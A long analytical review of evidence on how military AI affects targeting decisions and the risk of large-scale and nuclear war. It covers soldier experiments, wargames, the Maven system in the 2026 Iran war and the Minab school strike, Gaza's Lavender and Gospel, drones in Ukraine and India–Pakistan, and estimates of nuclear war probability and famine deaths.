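*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real targeting by using a replica of a decision-support system that a military had used to choose targets. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built the replica and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

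*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

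The finding is good evidence that these soldiers did not trust a recommendation more because it came from a machine, but weaker evidence that they would catch a bad one. For example, soldiers might approve 80% of the strikes proposed by officers and 70% of those proposed by software when only half of each are justified. They would trust the software less than the officers but still approve far too many of its strikes.

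Explaining an AI's recommendation can help a soldier spot an error, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which simplistic or overly demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. Experienced officials still seem to want explanations. When the Carnegie Endowment (2024) offered experts a hypothetical AI assistant during a simulated Taiwan crisis, they immediately asked how it worked, so they could judge its recommendations. Answering such questions would take up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

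Australian researchers found that trainee officers largely ignored AI advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 of them short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. Participants controlled a gun with a computer mouse, and their orders allowed them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. In some films, labels like those of image-recognition software named the objects on the screen correctly or incorrectly. Neither kind of label significantly changed how often participants made the right decision.

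Participants might have made fewer mistakes if they had not ignored the labels. In one set of films, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, as they appear to, participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera and the picture was sharp, which means they usually shot a person who posed no threat. Accurate labels did not noticeably help. Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. They had told participants in advance that the labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool.

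### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Kahn and colleagues compare a participant's answer with the truth, *Black Box Warfare* compares advice from software with advice from people, and the Australian study compares films with and without labels. The same soldier could follow an algorithm's wrong advice 8% of the time, trust an officer more than the algorithm, and ignore a label on a screen.

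The quality of the advice probably matters more. In the aircraft task, the adviser was right only about half the time, no better than chance, so participants lost little by ignoring it. People have less reason to check a system that is almost always right. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experiments with poor advice may therefore underestimate how often people would follow a rare mistake by a mature system. Similarly, if a nuclear warning system gives fewer false alarms, its operators may be more likely to believe one.

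The aircraft experiments also measured only one kind of automation bias, acting on bad advice. The task gave participants no chance to make a second kind of mistake, failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer makes this mistake by relying on the software to report any missile and no longer watching the radar.

Participants also had a lighter workload than officers using AI in war might have. The Australian trainees watched 12 films each, and the other participants also had few decisions to make. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that might find 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. An officer reviewing that many recommendations may stop scrutinising them partway through.

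Finally, an army can rely too heavily on AI even if its soldiers are wary of it. Early reports from Gaza described Israeli operators approving targets suggested by the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds, which seems to contradict the aversion that Shereshevsky and colleagues found among Israeli personnel. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the decision to rely on the system, and an experiment on individual soldiers would not detect it.

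### Which mistake is more dangerous

Distrust of AI can make escalation more or less likely, depending on the AI's advice. A sceptical officer may prevent a disaster by rejecting a mistaken recommendation to strike, but could cause one by disbelieving an AI that correctly identifies an approaching aircraft as civilian.

People have died both when crews trusted automated systems too much and when they trusted them too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to defer to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite mistake on the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,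 but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

This makes *Black Box Warfare* less reassuring. Soldiers who approve fewer strikes because software proposed them may cause less escalation, but the experiment did not test whether they would also dismiss software that advised against a strike. If people distrust only advice that calls for restraint, AI could add to the danger even among users who are sceptical of it overall.

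### Wargames in which people control AI

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has run crisis games about military AI for several years. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Joshua Keating (2026) describes playing a senior Chinese military leader in one of these games, during a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan. The players could switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of all Chinese ships in the area and could open fire by itself. It had reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody had used it in combat.

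Keating's group switched the system on but required a person to approve each shot. Every group in the game made the same choice and kept to it however dangerous the crisis became. This suggests that people are reluctant to hand lethal decisions to AI. The earlier game by Lamparth and colleagues suggests the same, since human experts were less willing than GPT-4 to let an AI weapon pick its targets.

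But a few days later in Keating's game, the system malfunctioned and killed American personnel, which brought the two countries to the brink of war. The accident was scripted, so the game can show how players and their imaginary governments might respond to an accident, but not how well human approval prevents one.

People can also be the more aggressive players. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a human team with an AI team, each acting as the US National Security Council during a Taiwan crisis. The humans consistently raised the stakes and signalled that they were willing to confront China, while the AI team tried to limit the confrontation. The AI team also produced long lists of recommendations covering nearly every angle, whereas the humans concentrated on a few large decisions. One exercise cannot establish which kind of team is generally safer.

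### How well the answers predict conduct

Answering a survey about nuclear war does not put participants at risk of dying in one. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade for completing the survey, and an MP who backed down in the Estonia scenario lost no allies or votes. Fear could make real leaders more cautious than these participants, but anger or the deaths of their own soldiers could make them less cautious.

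People's stated opinions are also a poor guide because an officer may doubt a system and still approve it. In the title of a 2023 article, the US Army officer Paul Lushenko made this point about American officers and military AI. A survey that measures trust would therefore not reveal how often officers use a system. The aircraft and shooting tasks avoid part of this problem because they record what participants do.

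Researchers often study the public because leaders are hard to recruit. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments, which found that elites generally respond to changes in a scenario much as the public does. But the MPs in their own study differed from the public on two of the three main questions, the credibility of the threat and the risk of accidents. MPs are also not the people who would advise a prime minister during an attack. Those advisers would have classified information, could consult allies, and might have years of experience with the rival's leaders.

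The experiments are therefore better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. For example, cadets followed 8% of the wrong advice they received, but that figure is not an estimate of how likely a president would be to follow a mistaken recommendation to use nuclear weapons. The cadets had seconds to identify a picture and nothing to lose, whereas a president would usually have advisers who could object, although an attack in progress might leave only minutes to hear them.

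Researchers cannot recreate the fear of nuclear war, but they can address other weaknesses in these experiments by making the advice more accurate, the workload heavier and the errors rarer, and by recruiting serving officers from more countries. CSIS wanted more players from outside the United States, and the Chinese and Russian participants in the aircraft study were ordinary city residents. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues for many more experimental wargames, partly because changes in the flow of information or the time available may matter more than fully autonomous weapons.

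None of these experiments tested whether rivalry itself makes people rely more on AI. To test this, researchers could give two groups of officers the same targeting task and the same software, which sometimes makes mistakes, and tell only one group that the enemy's AI selects targets within seconds. If that group checked the software's advice less carefully and approved more mistaken strikes, that would be direct evidence that competition can weaken human control even when a person still approves every attack.

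## What recent wars show about AI in combat

Several armed forces have now used AI in combat. Officers who rely on software in a real war face the consequences, unlike participants in an experiment. The armed forces control most of the records, so the public learns about this use mainly from official claims, leaks and the enemy.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

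Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how the Maven Smart System supported that pace. For each target, Maven identified the unit best placed to strike it and proposed an attack route. Officers could use Anthropic's Claude, which was added to the system in late 2024, to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the software could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role for Claude, reporting that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

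Cooper confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He did not name the tools, DefenseScoop noted. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was more specific in May. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled the strikes on 13,000 targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, adds a defensive use, in which AI helped to pass threat intelligence to aircrews. The officials' figures for time saved cover quite different tasks:

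| Task | Before | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting in general | Days | Seconds | Stanley |
| Coordinating targeting across the region | Weeks | Hours | Stanley |
| Sending threat intelligence to a cockpit | 20–30 minutes | 2–3 seconds | General Michael Conley, cited by The Washington Institute |

A strike can go no faster than its slowest step, so if software finds a target in seconds but a lawyer needs an hour to review it, the strike takes at least an hour. Stanley was also asking Congress to support a much larger rollout. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on how well Maven had performed in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The best public figures on its accuracy are old. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Maven identified objects correctly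 about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather.

AI clearly affected the pace of the Iran war. No public evidence shows that it affected the decision to start the war, though it may have done so indirectly by making a quick victory look likely. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war surprised them. This resembles the overconfidence that can make a peaceful bargain fail, but nobody has published what President Trump's advisers told him about AI before the attack. The speed did not bring a settlement. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 7 April, and by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still striking at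 the US presence in the region in late November.

AI may have influenced Iran's choice of targets in the Gulf more than its decision to attack there. Stanley testified that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and interpreted this as an attack on the source of America's advantage in AI. But Iran had other reasons to attack American partners in the region.

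### The school in Minab

On the first day, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children, according to most reports. Iranian state media counted 182 dead. The Trump administration has not publicly accepted blame, but a US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error.

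NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises the most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Walls separated it from the base by 2017, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. That listing went into Maven, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day.

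According to these officials, some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. It has since reportedly changed the system to check for such inconsistencies. There may also have been warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which three sources said that personnel, for the sake of speed, had ignored alerts in the Pentagon's targeting platform that old intelligence needed rechecking.

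*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed people rather than AI. This can be reconciled with accounts that emphasize AI, because people failed to correct the database and others may then have trusted software to catch the mistake. A planning staff without AI could have attacked the same wrongly labelled building, but it would probably have had fewer targets to review in the time available. More strikes lead to more mistakes even if accuracy stays the same. If 1% of targets were wrong, 1,000 strikes would include 10 mistakes and 13,000 would include 130.

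Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's urgency had shortened the time for finalising targets before Minab. The haste was not a response to an imminent enemy attack. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel, pointed out that the United States had chosen when to begin and had planned the targets. Cooper also confirmed to Congress that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had been cut from 10 people to one, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Minab is therefore evidence that fast targeting can go badly wrong, but weak evidence that competition with a rival was the cause.

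Central Command received the independent investigator's findings in April, according to KEYT. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report was still unpublished on 26 November. Without it, outsiders cannot confirm whether Maven recommended the school as a target or only passed on a target that people had nominated. They also cannot confirm who approved the target, how long the approvers looked at it, or whether they saw any warning.

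Officials have also disputed whether the school was on a military base. In May, Cooper said it was on an "active IRGC [Revolutionary Guards] cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission found that a wall had separated the school from the base and that murals and playgrounds made it clear that the building was a school. The mission, which is not a court, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to the Times of Israel's *UN mission*.

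### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel used two AI systems to help choose targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023: the Gospel, for buildings and other structures, and Lavender, for people. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. The Israeli military disputed the account.

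| | Officers quoted in +972 Magazine | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates how likely people are to be militants; it marked as many as 37,000 | A database that cross-references intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
| Human review | About 20 seconds per target, often only to check that the person was male | Analysts independently check that each target meets the legal and military rules |
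| Errors | About 10% of the people it marked | No published figure |

If both the officers' numbers were right, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though not everyone it marked was attacked. The officers spoke anonymously, and the military has released no records that would settle the matter. The two accounts could partly agree, because a database can rank people without issuing an order, and a tired officer may not check each target thoroughly even when formally required to check it.

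The Gospel's effect on the supply of targets is less disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021. A shortage of targets had previously limited how long a bombing campaign could continue at full intensity. But commanders, rather than the software, set the rules on how many civilian deaths to accept.

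The war in Gaza began with Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, and AI targeting did not cause it. Israel's AI targeting system, the Gospel, probably increased the pace of its bombing. The fighting later spread to Lebanon and Iran, but no public evidence links that spread to AI targeting, and Israel already had long-standing conflicts with Hezbollah and the Iranian government.

### Ukraine and Russia

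Most attack drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot who watches a video feed. Jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone descends, so manufacturers on both sides have added software that guides the drone over the last few hundred metres. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone keeps steering towards it after losing contact. Such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

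Letting the drone find its own target is much harder. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Russia's V2U drone can supposedly find its own targets, though Ukrainian intelligence is still the main source for that claim. Ukrainian intelligence found commercially available Nvidia processors in the wreckage, so secrecy about chips would do little to stop either side from building something similar.

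Russia and Ukraine quickly copy each other's innovations. In spring 2024, Russian troops began using drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Ukrainian companies were testing many designs of their own by the end of that year, and both armies used them widely in 2025. Russia in turn copied Ukraine's decision to create a separate branch of its forces for uncrewed systems. Ukraine announced its branch in February 2024, Russia's defence minister called for one that December, and Russia said in November 2025 that it had formed one.

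This is the most direct evidence that an opponent's weapons change what a state fields, which is the first link between AI competition and large-scale war. Each army had a specific problem and could inspect the other's solution on the battlefield. But they were already at war, when delay kills soldiers every day, so peacetime rivals may copy much more slowly. Competition also did not always push towards autonomy, since the fibre-optic cable got around jamming while keeping a person in control.

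Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, before either side had drones like these in large numbers, so the drones cannot explain how the war began. They have since made movement near the front extremely dangerous, which has slowed advances even as individual attacks have become faster.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Drones became prominent the next day. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harop drones, which circle an area and then dive into a target. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places that night. Neither count has independent confirmation. On 10 May the two countries attacked each other's military bases with missiles and other weapons, and agreed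 to a ceasefire the same day.

Drones broadened this conflict but did not start it, since India's first strikes came before the drone exchanges. The places India listed stretched along almost the whole western border, far beyond Kashmir. Drones also let each government retaliate and probe the other's air defences without risking pilots. The sequence of events fits two interpretations. Drones may have given both governments a way to respond without doing something worse, or two days of drone attacks may have kept the fighting going until the missile strikes.

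It is also unclear how much of this involved AI. A Harop can home in on radar signals or follow an operator's instructions, and neither government has said how it used its drones. The strike near Pakistan's nuclear command centres used a fast cruise missile, which left Pakistan's leaders little time to assess it. A weapon can create that time pressure even when a human selects its target.

### When a drone is lost

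One incident is an unusually good test of the idea that states react less strongly to the loss of a drone. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said that an American patrol plane with about 35 people aboard had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If the commander's account is true, the absence of a crew made Iran more willing to fire and the United States less willing to retaliate.

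Other incidents also ended without war. In March 2023, the United States said a Russian fighter had collided with one of its Reaper drones over the Black Sea. It protested and resumed its flights. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot some down, and Poland requested consultations with its allies.

A drone can still lead to a larger clash. After an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace in February 2018, Israel shot it down and attacked the base in Syria that controlled it. Syrian air defences then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel bombed a dozen Syrian and Iranian targets. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States hit more than 85 targets in response. States' restraint seems to depend on whether anyone dies and what the drone was doing, so they may not hold back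 if a swarm is sent to destroy a warship.

### Two failures of automated air defence

The Patriot and Vincennes accidents show how automation can fail in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at its radar. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked communications equipment that could have given its crew a wider view of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

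Ten days later, Patriot radars falsely detected a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, a commander ordered launchers made ready without realising that a battery set to fire automatically would then launch. Its missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's largely automatic operating procedure suited a heavy missile attack. But Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

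The cruiser USS Vincennes had the opposite problem on 3 July 1988. It was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 descending towards them. The captain fired, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner. O'Connor recalls that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The displays also made the mistake easier to make, because the crew had to work out from changing numbers whether the aircraft was climbing.

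Requiring a person to approve each launch might have saved the F/A-18 pilot, but the Vincennes already had such a requirement. Neither failure led to a larger war. The Patriots hit allies, who had no reason to suspect an attack. Iran believed that the United States had shot down the airliner deliberately, yet two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision by convincing Iranian leaders that America was about to join the war against them. An accident between rivals in a crisis could instead lead to a larger war.

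### Limits of the evidence

Secrecy can hide both the benefits and the failures of military AI. Minab became known because missiles killed children in a place that journalists could examine and satellites could photograph. A strike that Maven helped to cancel would leave nothing to film, and an accident that ended without visible harm could stay secret for years, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 did. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven was introduced, but changes in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could also explain the increase.

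There are also too few cases to reveal a change in a small risk. If AI doubled the chance of a crisis becoming a large war from 1% to 2%, the chance of getting through ten crises without a large war would fall only from 90% to 82%. Ten crises without a large war would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled. In these recent wars, India and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states to fight each other directly, and their fighting lasted four days.

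Evidence from recent wars leaves out the wars that never happened, and arms-race studies that examine only disputes have a similar gap. If a government decided not to attack because of better intelligence, there would be no battle to study, and the government would have little reason to explain its decision. Researchers would also need records of crises that ended peacefully, including the software's output and whether leaders believed it.

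## Estimates of how likely a large war is and how many it would kill

Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so researchers cannot estimate the risk by counting past wars. They instead use the length of time without such a war, models of how one could start, and the judgment of experts and trained forecasters. Their central estimates of the annual probability range from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 50.

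### Base rates

The world has had at least two nuclear-armed states since 1949, and in those 77 years none has used a nuclear weapon against another. If the risk of such an attack had been 4% a year, the chance of going 77 years without one would have been only about 4%. At 1% a year it would have been 46%, and at 0.1% a year, 93%. The record makes a high annual risk unlikely, but it is only weak evidence on whether the risk is closer to 1% or 0.1%. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, applied a similar test to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and could reject only rates above 8% a year.

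One way to get a single estimate is to treat every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update on 77 years without a large war. The average is then 1/(77 + 2), or 1.3% a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives about half that, and the record gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

Near misses are hard to use as evidence of how likely a nuclear war is because historians disagree about how close they came to one. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. In some accounts, its captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In others, the submarine never came close to firing. Baum and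 colleagues decline to calculate a probability from their list because that would take too much guesswork.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back through the failures that could lead to it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must coincide, and adds the rates of separate routes that could each cause the disaster. Engineers use such methods for nuclear power and spaceflight, and Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that they can help estimate the risk of catastrophes that have never happened.

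Barrett and colleagues modelled an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. In the American system, a false alarm has to get through four steps:

- One sensor reports a possible missile, and officers confer to check it. This happened 43 to 255 times a year between 1977 and 1983.
- A second kind of sensor seems to confirm the report. In the same period this happened either twice a year or not at all.
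- Officers take the threat seriously enough to brief the president. No American case is publicly known. The closest Russian equivalent came in 1995, after Norway launched a scientific rocket.
- The president orders a launch before anyone discovers the mistake. This has never happened.

In the model, a single sensor's alarm during a crisis counts as a sign of attack if officers cannot explain it in time. At the average American rate for those years, a three-week crisis would produce about eight first-step alarms in each country. Crises account for roughly half of the estimated risk, even though the model's most likely rate is one crisis in 50 years.

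The median estimate is 0.9% a year and the mean is 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median drops to 0.3%.

The last step is the weakest part of the calculation. For an event that has never happened in n opportunities, the model's formula gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2), so one serious alarm without a launch would give a one in three chance of a launch at the next one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are better at producing a range than a best estimate, and that some of their inputs are probably too high. But their tree leaves out other routes to war, including deliberate attack. They also assume that Russian procedures resemble American ones, whereas Podvig's account of the 1983 alarm suggests that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching.

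In the model, halving the number of false alarms reduces the risk by less than half, which matters for AI. Fewer past alarms mean fewer recorded cases of officials dismissing one, so the formula assigns a higher chance that they will believe the next. This effect comes from the statistical method and is not evidence about how officials behave.

### Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts' forecasts, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute surveyed nuclear specialists, most with at least five years' experience, and "superforecasters", people who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments. The median participant in these two groups spent nine hours on two surveys between March and August 2024. A sample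 of the American public answered a shorter version.

The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers | Equivalent annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| American public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

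The experts' median forecast is five times the superforecasters', but the experts differ even more from one another. Those with high forecasts pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, new military technology and weaker arms control, while those with low forecasts emphasised deterrence and argued that killing 10 million people would require attacks on major cities.

One of the other questions used the same definition of an inadvertent attack as the fault tree, so the estimates can be compared directly. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance of such an attack anywhere in the world by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%. The fault tree's median of 0.9% a year would give about 5% over the same period for the United States and Russia alone, which is about four times the experts' figure and 50 times the superforecasters'.

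Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved within about six months. Nobody has a comparable record on nuclear catastrophe, and waiting will not provide much of one. If one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 at 1% and another puts it at 5%, they give the absence of one a 99% and a 95% chance. Two decades without a catastrophe would therefore favour the first forecaster by odds of only 1.04 to 1.

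As a partial substitute, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median expert's forecast. The third of experts who predicted it least accurately gave catastrophe a median probability of 25%, compared with 2% for the most accurate third. However, an expert could predict colleagues' forecasts well and still misjudge how likely a war is.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Specialists and superforecasters had four months and financial or other incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much.

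More recent surveys add little. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a Harvard seminar in October 2025, presented the same medians. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveyed 447 people in late 2025. According to interez.sk's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036. Ich názor vás nepoteší*, 41% expected another world war by 2036, and 78.5% expected no use of nuclear weapons by then. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent had put the chance of a world war at 45%, all of them might have answered no when asked whether they expected one.

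### How annual risks add up

A small annual risk of war becomes large if it lasts long enough. If the risk is p each year, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% a year, the chance over 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. Adding the annual risks would give 50%, which is too high because it counts a future with wars in two different years twice.

The table shows what happens if something, such as a dangerous use of AI, makes the annual risk a fifth higher.

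| Annual risk | Chance over 50 years | Chance if the annual risk is a fifth higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (median superforecaster) | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.25% (median expert) | 11.8% | 13.9% |
| 1% (close to the fault tree's median) | 39.5% | 45.3% |

The same relative increase adds half a percentage point in the first row and almost six points in the last. Estimating how much AI changes the risk of war therefore requires an estimate of the risk without AI.

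These calculations assume that the risk stays constant, although real risk probably jumps during crises. They also assume that the annual risk is known. If it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of a war within 50 years is about 33% instead of 39.5%.

### How much of the risk comes from AI

No estimate in this literature isolates the effect of military AI on the probability of nuclear war. The closest comes from Williams and colleagues, who asked experts and superforecasters how a policy adopted by the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The five countries would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and would stop using high-risk AI models in those systems. The median expert thought this would cut the risk by 20%, and the median superforecaster by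 7%.

Those percentages may differ from the share of the risk that participants attributed to dangerous AI in nuclear command, because states might cheat, the joint work might build trust, and the other four nuclear-armed states would not be taking part. The question also left out AI in conventional weapons and any wars that AI might prevent. Experts expected the same 20% reduction from reviews in which each nuclear state looked for ways its own systems could cause a launch by mistake.

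Participants also considered a future in which better tracking had made American, Russian or Chinese missile submarines significantly less reliable for retaliation. The median forecast of catastrophe did not change, despite a common worry that AI will raise the risk in this way. Either participants doubted that less reliable submarines would matter much for deterrence or they expected states to adapt.

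AI could also add to nuclear risk by making conventional wars more likely, and the survey allows a rough estimate of how much. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and said that an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. If one person held all these median views, their 5% risk of catastrophe would become 11.5% with an invasion and about 2.8% without one. If AI raised the chance of an invasion from 25% to 35%, a figure invented for illustration, the overall risk would rise from 5% to about 5.9%. This may overstate AI's effect, because an invasion might raise people's forecasts partly by revealing how hostile the two countries already are.

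Most experts have described AI's effects without putting numbers on them. For the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists about AI combined with other commercial technology. They identified three main risks:

- Nuclear forces become more vulnerable, particularly through the people who run them. An enemy could use phone data to identify these people, then deceive, harass or blackmail them.
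- Escalation could follow new paths, including some that begin with unreliable information from AI.
- More states or terrorists could acquire nuclear weapons.

They also saw three benefits: more reliable warning of attack, nuclear deterrents that are harder to disable, and better tools for arms control. The list is not a consensus, and none of the six interview questions asked for a probability, so the list cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

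In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI could amplify leaders' psychological blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis.

### Deaths from explosions and famine

Nuclear explosions kill through blast, heat and radiation, but a resulting famine could kill many more people. If enough soot from burning cities reaches the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, it can cause a nuclear winter, blocking sunlight for years and ruining harvests around the world.

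Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the effects on food in a 2022 article in *Nature Food*. These are three of their cases:

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
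| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In these cases, famine threatens nine to fifteen times as many people as the explosions kill. The totals depend on the assumptions that international food trade stops and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive. Countries could save many lives by continuing to trade or quickly changing what they grow, but looting or hoarding could cause more deaths.

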